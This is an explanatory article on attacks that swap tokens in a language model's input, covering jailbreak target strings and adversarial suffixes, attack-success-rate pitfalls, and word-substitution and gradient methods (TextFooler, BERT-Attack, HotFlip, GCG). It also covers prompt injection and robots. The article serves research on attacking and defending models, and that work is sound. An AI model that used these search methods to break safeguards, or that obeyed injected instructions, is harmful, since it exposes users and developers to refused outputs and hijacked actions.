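# Attacks on language models by token substitution and gradient-free search, and what carries over to robots

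## What the attacker searches for and what the attacker can see

A token substitution attack changes the words a language model reads. The attacker replaces one word or word fragment in the input with another, runs the model, and keeps the change if the output is closer to what the attacker wants. After enough rounds, a chat model may answer a request it had refused, or a classifier may label a film review negative that it had labelled positive. An attacker with a copy of the model can use gradients to predict which replacements will help. If the attacker can only send queries, they have to try candidates and compare the results, which is called gradient-free search. Researchers have used these methods on text classifiers and chat assistants, and the question now is whether they also work on robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

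### Tokens, refusals and the target string

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary V, typically with about 100,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in V comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until a stopping rule ends the reply.

The model produces refusals through the same loop. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that a model's training text inevitably includes harmful material. Before release, developers therefore usually give the model further training, called safety alignment, that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This training changes probabilities, so that an apology becomes the likely opening of a reply to such a request and agreement becomes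 unlikely, though not necessarily impossible.

The attacker therefore picks a target string, usually the opening of a compliant answer, and looks for input that makes it likely. Take a cooking assistant whose developers have, for some reason, trained it to refuse pancake recipes. The request r is fixed. The attacker appends a string of free tokens x, an adversarial suffix, and wants the reply to open with the target y, say "Sure, take two eggs". If y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the task is to choose x from V so as to minimise

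L(x) = − Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | r, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss in slightly different notation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole target, token by token. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.0072 and the loss is about 4.9. If a swap in the suffix raises the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0. The first token accounts for nearly all of the initial loss in this example, and some attacks measure only that token. Yi and colleagues describe a random search that keeps a change whenever the log-probability of an opening word such as "Sure" goes up.

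The target string is only a proxy for the reply the attacker wants, because a reply can start by agreeing and then refuse. Yi and colleagues mention one attack whose designers saw replies that did both, so they added a penalty on refusal words.

### Why words are harder to search than pixels

Much of the theory of such attacks was developed for images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by a fraction of a per cent, and a gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the input) gives the direction in which to change each pixel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gradient methods apply directly to images because images form a continuous domain. Tokens are discrete. Nothing in the vocabulary lies one per cent of the way from "egg" to "flour", so an attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and the gradient at the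 current token is at best a guess at how the replacement will affect the loss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and it describes gradient attacks on text as still unreliable.

The number of possible strings is also enormous. With 25 free positions and 100,000 tokens to choose from at each, there are 100,000²⁵ = 10¹²⁵ strings, or about 2⁴¹⁵. (Pandya and colleagues, who give this example, mistakenly print 2⁴⁵⁰.) An exhaustive search is impossible, and even the strings that differ from the current one in a single token number about 2.5 million, too many to test at every step. A practical attack therefore tests a small sample of these neighbours, and methods differ mainly in how they choose it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method for chat models,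 uses gradients to shortlist candidates, while random search does not.

Text is easier to attack than images in one respect. An attacker who alters a photograph has to keep the distortion small or a person will notice it. Pandya and colleagues point out that no comparable limit applies to a language model, which may accept tens of thousands of tokens at once, and that people are unlikely to notice a long string inside an email or a web page.

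### From weights to a bare label

How well an attacker can search depends on what they can observe each time they run the model. White-box access, meaning access to the weights, reveals the most. The attacker can inspect internal states and compute gradients, using a single backward pass to estimate how every possible token swap would change the loss. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights.

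An attacker without the weights may still receive the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, for the whole vocabulary. The attacker cannot compute gradients but can calculate the exact loss of any candidate by running the model on it. Commercial interfaces have tended to return only the log-probabilities of a few leading tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, allowed between zero and five alternatives at each position, while the reference page *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, from OpenAI's Java library, sets the limit at the 20 most likely tokens. The attacker receives no score for a token ranked below the limit. Both the full logits and the short list count as score access.

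Often the attacker sees no scores. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an outsider who tests Anthropic's recent models through the ordinary interface and sees only the text of the reply, without weights or log-probabilities. The attacker has to judge from the wording whether an attempt came closer to succeeding, perhaps with the help of a second model that grades replies. A classifier that returns only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", reveals even less. Both cases are output-only access.

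The pancake example shows what the attacker loses with less access. Suppose a swap raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.4%. With full logits, the attacker sees a fourfold improvement and keeps the swap. With a list of the 20 most likely tokens, the attacker sees the improvement only if 0.4% is enough to put "Sure" on the list. With text alone, the model will almost certainly return the same apology before and after the swap, so the attacker can't tell that the swap helped.

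The query budget is the number of times an attack may run the target model. It matters because each run usually takes time or money. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a given defence at all. For an attacker who pays by the query, or who must wait for a robot arm to finish moving, the budget can determine whether an attack is practical.

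Papers disagree about what "black-box" means. NIST applies it to attackers who know little or nothing about a system beyond what queries return, which may be labels or confidence scores. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) also calls its attacks black-box, although its adaptive attacker reads the output probabilities. Nasr and colleagues use the term for both cases but distinguish them by adding "with logits" or "generation only". *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes attacks that use log-probabilities as gray-box. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, treats access to logits as white-box, and so do Yi and colleagues, who even list the random search described above among gradient-based attacks. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) counts even observing the model's responses as gray-box and reserves "black-box"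 for attackers who can only send input. In work on models that also take images, "gray-box" can refer to access to part of the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for an attacker who has one component, such as the vision encoder, but not the rest. A "black-box attack" may therefore have had every output probability to work with, or none, and readers can only tell which by checking what the attacker received.

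### Labels, jailbreaks and injected instructions

What counts as misbehaviour depends on the attacker's goal. Against a classifier, the goal is a wrong label. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) separates targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, from untargeted ones, which accept any error. These attacks usually come with conditions that the altered text should keep its meaning and should not seem odd to a human reader. Without such conditions, an attacker could succeed trivially by changing "a good film" to "a bad film", which flips the label but makes the new label correct.

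A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who no longer has to preserve the meaning of a text and can add a suffix of gibberish if it works.

Prompt injection has a different victim, the user. A third party plants text in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page it is to summarise, so that the model follows the third party's instructions instead of the user's. Nasr and colleagues list leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails as examples of the harm. The planted instruction may be harmless in itself. Users routinely ask models to forward a message to a given address, for example, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop the attack. The model has to distinguish the user's instructions from the third party's, although it receives both in a single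 sequence of tokens.

The loss function above works for both jailbreaks and injections, but the two differ in which tokens the attacker controls and how much of the remaining input the attacker knows. A jailbreaker writes the request, while an injector may not know what the user has typed. Pandya and colleagues give their attacker the full context to test the worst case, and concede that this is often unrealistic.

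### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every study reports its results as an attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A study takes n harmful requests, allows up to K responses to each, and counts a request as a success if a judge passes any of its responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed.

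More tries therefore mean a higher success rate, even if the attack is no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works on 1% of single tries has a success rate of about 18% with twenty tries and 60% with ninety.

Published comparisons have made this mistake. The 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, reported an ASR of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that GCG was scored on one response per request and Generation Exploitation on the best of 392. At a 1% chance per response, 392 responses yield at least one success 98% of the time. They also gave the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat the same 160 requests that an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods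 had used. With no attack, and 50 replies sampled per request at a setting that makes output very random, the ASR was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge. The 83% is partly due to the requests, some of which were hardly harmful (the earlier study measured 31% for a single try with no attack), but a search still has to clearly beat repeated sampling before its ASR is good evidence that the search helps.

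The number of tries matters as much for current models as for those older ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes prompt-injection results for two Claude models at one try and at fifteen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Claude model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column below gives the formula's prediction from the one-try figure.

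| Model | One try | More tries | If tries were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | about 100% | VentureBeat |

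The measured rates are all lower than predicted, and much lower once there are hundreds of tries. This is probably because the cases differ in difficulty, so the attack succeeds early on the easy ones and later tries go to cases where it rarely works. An attacker who learns from each failure could instead raise the rates. The twenty-try rate therefore can't be calculated from the one-try rate and has to be measured.

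The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on 50 requests against Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, and the newer Qwen3. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A language model that graded the answers for substance put the rate at 2.7%. Of the 50 final Vicuna answers the team read, 31 only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual answers, so they do not say which judge is more accurate in general, but the keyword check seems less credible here.

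A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each model and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from either. The expected measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge is too severe with the first model and too lenient with the second. They suspect a similar bias between attacks, since a nonsense suffix may confuse a model into rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance. If so, the published figures overstate the success of attacks that search over tokens.

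Finally, the denominator varies. *Antares-Smaug* counts only items that the model gets right when it isn't under attack. Anthropic reports 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a web browser with its newest safeguards on, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 63% in the table, because Anthropic divides by the number of attacks, and the test and the safeguards also differ.

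### Robots that take instructions in words

Language models enter robots in two main ways. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, describes a chain in which one module turns sensor data into observations, a planner turns the instruction and those observations into a plan, a policy turns the plan into actions, and a controller turns the actions into motor commands. In many robots the planner is a language model, or a version that also takes images. It writes steps or program code for other software to carry out, so the attacker's target string carries over almost unchanged. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy combines planning and action in one model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The attacker of a VLA policy tries to make a movement likely rather than a sentence, and a single movement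 may have little effect on the outcome, because each action changes the next camera images. Checking whether a swapped word has misdirected the robot can therefore require a rollout, a complete run of the task in simulation or on hardware.

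## Word substitution against text classifiers

Researchers developed gradient-free search over words on text classifiers several years before anyone used it against chat models. A classifier often returns a probability for each label, so the attacker needs no target string and can measure progress by how far the probability of the correct label falls. The hard part is making sure that label is still correct for the altered text.

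### Four components

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides a word-substitution attack into four components, following an earlier paper by Morris and colleagues. The goal defines what counts as success, such as any wrong label. The transformation is the kind of change the attacker may make, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints rule out texts that stray too far from the original meaning or are too ungrammatical, and the search method determines which of the remaining texts to try.

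The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, the set of altered texts the attacker would accept. A text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions before any constraint applies. With three substitutes per word, a four-word text has 255 altered versions, few enough for an attacker to try them all, but a 20-word text has about a trillion.

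### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard point of comparison. It needs score access. Suppose a classifier reads the four-word review "surprisingly warm, funny film" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.94. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and scores the word by how much the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score, which moves the word up the ranking.

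| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| funny | 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

TextFooler removes function words such as "the" from the ranking (there are none here) and starts with "funny". It looks for substitutes using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It takes the nearest words, up to 50, with a cosine similarity to "funny" above 0.7. Say it finds "amusing", "humorous", "comical", "comedy" and "odd". A part-of-speech check removes "comedy", which is a noun. TextFooler then puts each remaining word into the review and measures how similar the new sentence is to the old one, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. "Odd" fails this test because "funny" does not mean "strange" here.

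The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.85 with "amusing", 0.80 with "humorous" and 0.62 with "comical". None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "comical", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "warm". Of the two candidates that pass the filters this time, "cordial" lowers the probability to 0.46 and "lukewarm" to 0.21. Both flip the label, so TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is more similar to the original, say "cordial". The classifier now labels "surprisingly cordial, comical film" as negative, while a human reader would probably still take it as praise. The attack used ten queries: one for the original, four for the deletions and five for the candidates.

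This kind of search is called greedy, because it takes the best replacement available at each word and never goes back to reconsider.

Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model that was then among the best available, as a classifier for each task and then attacked it with TextFooler. On film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review. On the same task, the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell from 80.7% to 3.1%.

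### Other searches and other sources of words

A year earlier, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and breeds new ones from the best. The attack makes 60 copies of a review and changes one randomly chosen word in each, replacing it with whichever of a few near-synonyms most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no copy flips the label, the algorithm draws pairs of parents, favouring those that came closest, and builds each child by choosing each word at random from one parent or the other, so useful changes from different texts can end up in the same one. It then changes one more word in each child. The best text goes into the next round unchanged, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

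The genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time against an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews, and it changed 14.7% of the words. The same word-changing step without a population succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the search and the source of substitutes. Its search, particle swarm optimisation, also maintains 60 texts. Each text moves towards the best version of itself so far and the best text the swarm has found. It moves by copying words from those two texts with some probability, and further random changes help the swarm explore.

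The substitutes came from HowNet, a dictionary that labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one carries the same labels as a sense of the other. For short film reviews, HowNet supplied about 11 substitutes per word, while word vectors and a thesaurus each supplied about three. Against BERT, HowNet with a swarm search succeeded 91.2% of the time. Success fell to 74.8% when a greedy search replaced the swarm, and to 74.4% when word vectors replaced HowNet, so the larger supply of words helped about as much as the better search.

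*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacements. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can list words that fit any position in a sentence. BERT-ATTACK ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs an ordinary copy of BERT once over the sentence and takes the top predictions at each position as candidates. These candidates suit the context, so a separate grammar check is less necessary, but they may change the meaning. In "I like the cat", for example, "dog" would fit just as well as "cat". Li and colleagues therefore leave the original word visible to BERT, which makes it favour similar words. On sentiment tasks they also use a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT's predictions do not distinguish them from synonyms.

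Li and colleagues compared the three attacks on BERT classifiers. AG's News is a set of short news items sorted by topic. SNLI tests natural language inference by having the model read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks on SNLI changed only the second sentence.

| Test set (average length) | Accuracy before | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
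|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (215 words) | 90.9% | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News (43 words) | 94.2% | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI (8 words) | 89.4% | Genetic | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
| | | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
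| | | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

These results are now history, since the models are tiny by current standards. The comparison also has a flaw. The three attacks draw on different words and apply different filters, so the table cannot show which search method is best. (The genetic attack's IMDB figures rest on only 50 reviews as well.)

### Comparing search methods on equal terms

Yoo and colleagues criticised earlier papers for this and ran the search methods in identical search spaces. Their plain greedy search tries every possible replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step, eight in the version below. HotFlip, an earlier attack that uses gradients to choose replacements, introduced beam search to this field. The figures are for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries.

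| Search method | Success, word vectors | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

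The search space affects the success rate much more than the search method does. Moving from word vectors to HowNet raises that rate by 42 to 58 percentage points in every row, while the best and worst methods within a column differ by 17 or 24 points. Across nearly all the tests, the particle swarm needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and succeeded only 1.2% more often.

Yoo and colleagues then limited the number of queries per text, to up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, ranking the words first gave the best results when the limit was low, but plain greedy search and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and the swarm did worse. On SNLI, the sentences are so short that ranking was not worth the queries it used. They recommend ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search or a swarm otherwise.

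Ranking the words mainly helps an attacker who wants to change few of them. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler with the share of changed words held fixed, and replacing its ranking with a random order raised BERT's accuracy under attack on the short film reviews from 11.5% to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through every word. On the same dataset, using word vectors, a random order succeeded 17.6% of the time and the deletion ranking 17.0%, and the random order needed 12 queries rather than 29. With HowNet, however, ranking gave a clear advantage on long reviews.

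An attacker with white-box access can rank the words by gradient and avoid the queries that deletion needs. On Yelp with word vectors, gradient ranking had a success rate of 33.2% in 55 queries, about the same rate as deletion with less than a third of the queries. With HowNet, its success rate was 77.6%, compared with 91.9% for deletion.

Researchers are still developing attacks that use genetic algorithms. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) guides a genetic algorithm with word vectors and reports larger drops in accuracy than other leading attacks. Yoo and colleagues' argument implies that such a gain can be attributed to the genetic search only if the attacks are compared in the same search space.

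### When the attacker sees only the label

All of these searches rely on the classifier's probabilities. An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing until it flips. Attacks for this setting therefore start by altering the text heavily enough to flip the label, then undo as much of the change as they can while the label stays wrong.

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. It then tests whether each original word can be put back without restoring the correct label. It ranks the words that can by how close each would bring the text to the original, and puts them back in that order until the next one would undo the attack. A genetic algorithm then refines the result.

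In the earlier example, suppose random synonyms produce "oddly cordial, comical movie", which the classifier labels negative. The attacker restores "film" and then "surprisingly", and the label stays negative both times. Restoring "warm" turns the label positive again, so the attacker keeps "cordial". The attacker ends up with the same text as TextFooler without seeing the classifier's probabilities.

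This approach needs many queries because the attacker has to check the label after every change. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four such attacks on a BERT classifier for SNLI, including LeapAttack and TextHoaxer, each with 1,000 queries per text. All four reduce the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%, probably because success depends almost entirely on the first stage, when the attacker may change words freely, and the attacks differ only in how well they repair the text afterwards. The altered texts' average similarity to the originals ranges from 0.35 for LeapAttack to 0.54 for the best two attacks. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's probabilities, needed 60 queries to reduce accuracy to 4.0%.

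### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Filters that check meaning let some bad substitutes through. In the film example, "lukewarm" would have flipped the label more decisively than "cordial", but "surprisingly lukewarm" is hardly praise, so "negative" would be a fair label. Published examples have the same problem. Jin and colleagues note that replacing "kid" with "girl" can turn a sentence that follows from another into one that doesn't. Li and colleagues present changing "Some" to "Many" in "Some rooms have balconies" as a success. After the change, the classifier no longer finds a contradiction with the claim that all of the rooms have balconies, but a careful reader might well agree with it.

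Human ratings of altered text vary a good deal between studies. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, whose answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also compared the two versions on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and their average rating was 2.23, near the midpoint. In Li and colleagues' test on inference, human accuracy fell from 90% on the original sentences to 70% on the altered ones. Zang and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the label of 90% of original short reviews but only 65.5% to 74.5% of altered ones, depending on the attack and the classifier. Substitution probably affects short texts more because each word carries more of the meaning.

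Zang and colleagues also relaxed the word-vector limits of the genetic attack. Its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of attacks that both succeeded and kept the label, which changed little, from 49% to 47%. Against an LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, less than half the gain in success rate.

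Stricter constraints lower the success rate. One of the search spaces in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark resembles TextFooler's, with the same type of word vectors and a part-of-speech check, but it measures sentence similarity with a different tool and appears to set tighter limits. An attack using the same deletion ranking succeeds far less often in that space.

| BERT classifier | TextFooler, original constraints | Same ranking, Yoo and colleagues' constraints |
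|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 87% | 17.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93% | 33.7% |
| SNLI | 96% | 18.5% |

The comparison is rough because the middle column converts Jin and colleagues' accuracies into success rates, and each team trained its own classifiers. Still, differences of 60 to 77 points are too large for training to explain. TextFooler's similarity check may be part of the explanation. According to its pseudocode, the attack compares each new sentence with the version it has already altered, which would let small shifts add up over several replacements, although the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original. Generous rules about what counted as a synonym were thus a major reason for the near-total collapse of BERT's accuracy in 2019 and 2020.

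### Language models used as classifiers

Developers can now classify a review by asking a general language model whether it is positive. Many such models return text without probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) asks the model how sure it is and uses the answer in place of the missing score, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on the slow label-only approach.

The attack prompts the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for most tasks, and then asks how confident it is in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess adds points to its label, more for higher confidence, and a label's share of the total serves as its probability. The attack then randomly chooses up to five words, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if the correct label's score falls. In one example, replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score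 for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78. The result, "a blithely serious heed", shows that swaps can still change the meaning, even though the attack discards sentences whose similarity to the original is below 0.84.

Formento and colleagues tested two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On short film reviews, their attack using elicited confidence lowered Llama's accuracy from 90.6% to 72.7%, a success rate of 19.7%. SSPAttack, a label-only method, had a success rate of 9.7%. Successful attacks took 26 queries on average with elicited confidence and 83 without. When failed attempts are also counted, however, SSPAttack uses fewer queries, averaging 11 compared with 22 for the new method. The highest success rate, 45.7%, was on yes-or-no questions that Llama answered correctly only 60% of the time before the attack. Many of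 those answers must have been close to guesses, which are easy to overturn.

The method also assumes that the attacker can ask the model questions. An attacker who controls only the review cannot ask for a confidence rating, because a company's software writes the prompt and reads the answer.

To use fewer queries, Chen and colleagues instead trained the attacker in advance. Their method, RL-ATTACK, adapts about 0.6 million of a BERT model's 110 million parameters to propose replacement tokens. During training, it samples replacements at random positions, runs the target on the result, and receives a reward equal to the drop in the probability of the correct label. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded replacements more likely. The method computes gradients for the attacker's own model but needs only probabilities from the target. To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK removes each token in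 turn to find the three most influential ones, then tries up to 40 replacements for each.

On SNLI, the trained attacker reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries. On the two parts of MNLI, a more varied inference test, accuracy fell to 0.90% and 0.80% with 15 and 16 queries. Without training, the same attacker still reduced SNLI accuracy to 5.73% with 18 queries, which suggests that much of its strength comes from the search and the freedom to use almost any token. The query counts exclude the training phase, which Chen and colleagues consider minor because they train offline against cheap models. Training queries would matter more to an attacker who had to train against a paid or closely monitored service.

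RL-ATTACK is also less constrained than TextFooler. It has no grammar constraint, and although its reward can include a term for preserved meaning, the weight of that term was zero in the reported runs. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" changes the classifier's answer. The reported share of tokens changed on SNLI is 5.1%, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler, but Chen and colleagues presumably count the unaltered first sentence as well, since a single change in an eight-word sentence is 12.5%.

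The same design was much less effective against a recent chat model. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker, RL-ATTACK, on Llama Guard 4, a classifier that flags unsafe text, and then used it to alter harmful requests to GPT-5.4-mini. Llama Guard rated 92.6% of the replies safe, compared with 97.7% for the untrained attacker. OpenAI's moderation tool rated 84.0% and 84.4% safe, a difference well within the margin of error. The two classifiers also gave conflicting results for PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR was more effective than RL-ATTACK according to Llama Guard, which rated 77.6% of the replies safe, but less effective according to OpenAI's tool, which rated 97.0% safe.

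## Choosing token swaps with the model's gradients

An adversarial suffix doesn't have to make sense, so an attacker who targets a chat model can't narrow the search to a few synonyms per word. With white-box access, the attacker can instead narrow it by estimating how each swap would change the loss. GCG, the method that gradient-free searches are usually compared with, makes this estimate with one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient.

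### A linear estimate of each swap

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. Only some points in the space of embeddings correspond to tokens, but the model can also compute a loss at the points between them, and the loss changes smoothly as the embedding changes.

Suppose one position in the suffix holds token a, with embedding e_a. The attacker keeps every other token fixed and treats the loss L as a function of the embedding e at that position. Close to e_a, this function is nearly linear:

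L(e) ≈ L(e_a) + g · (e − e_a)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at e_a, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Inserting the embedding of another token, e_b, gives the estimated effect of replacing a with b:

L(e_b) − L(e_a) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

One backward pass yields g for every position. The attacker then takes the dot product of g with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary, which takes less compute than running the model on each swap. At each position, g · e_a is the same for all candidates, so the attacker can rank them by g · e_b alone.

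*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for attacks on text classifiers. It used one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the entry for the token in use and a 0 in the entry for every other token in the vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to entry b equals g · e_b, so the two versions agree. HotFlip looks for the swap with the largest positive estimate, to raise the loss on the correct label. An attacker with a target string looks for the most negative estimate, to lower that string's loss.

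Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly swapped single characters in news items. Using beam search, they made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the items with at least 90% confidence. Swapping whole words was much harder. When each new word had to closely match the old one in meaning and part of speech, one or two swaps changed the label of only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

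### Where the estimate fails

The estimate is reliable only near the current embedding, and the embeddings of other tokens may be far away. A toy model with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate can fail. The loss at the point (u, v) is u² + v², which is lowest at (0, 0). The suffix currently contains "egg", at (2, 1), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (4, 2). The attacker considers three replacements.

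| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| flour | (1, 1) | −4 | −3 |
| spoon | (2, 2) | +2 | +3 |
| whisk | (−2, 3) | −12 | +8 |

For "flour", the difference from "egg" is (−1, 0), so the estimated change in loss is 4 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = −4. The loss actually falls by 3, from 5 to 2. The estimate correctly ranks "flour" ahead of "spoon". Both swaps are short moves, so the linear approximation is fairly good.

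"Whisk" has the best estimate of the three but is the worst choice. The swap crosses the bottom of the bowl and climbs the far side, where the slope at "egg" no longer predicts the loss. The linear formula gives a loss of −7, a fall of 12 from 5, even though a negative log-probability can't be below zero. An attacker who trusted the estimates would choose "whisk", but running the model on all three candidates would show that "flour" is the best choice. Later attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then compute the exact loss for each one.

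### Universal triggers, AutoPrompt and ARCA

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the estimate to find a short string that causes the same error on almost any input. They placed a few filler words in front of a batch of examples, averaged the gradient over the batch, and shortlisted the best replacements at each position. Then, moving from left to right, they kept the replacements with the lowest exact loss. Testing more candidates at each position greatly improved the results.

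Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, a test of inference between pairs of sentences, one added word cut accuracy on one class from about 90% to below 1%. Most of the words that worked on SNLI were already strongly associated with the wrong label in the training data, so the search had largely found a shortcut the classifiers had learned. Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by searching for a trigger that made it produce text resembling 30 offensive statements. Later attacks that use a target string are similar, but they aim for an exact opening rather than similar content.

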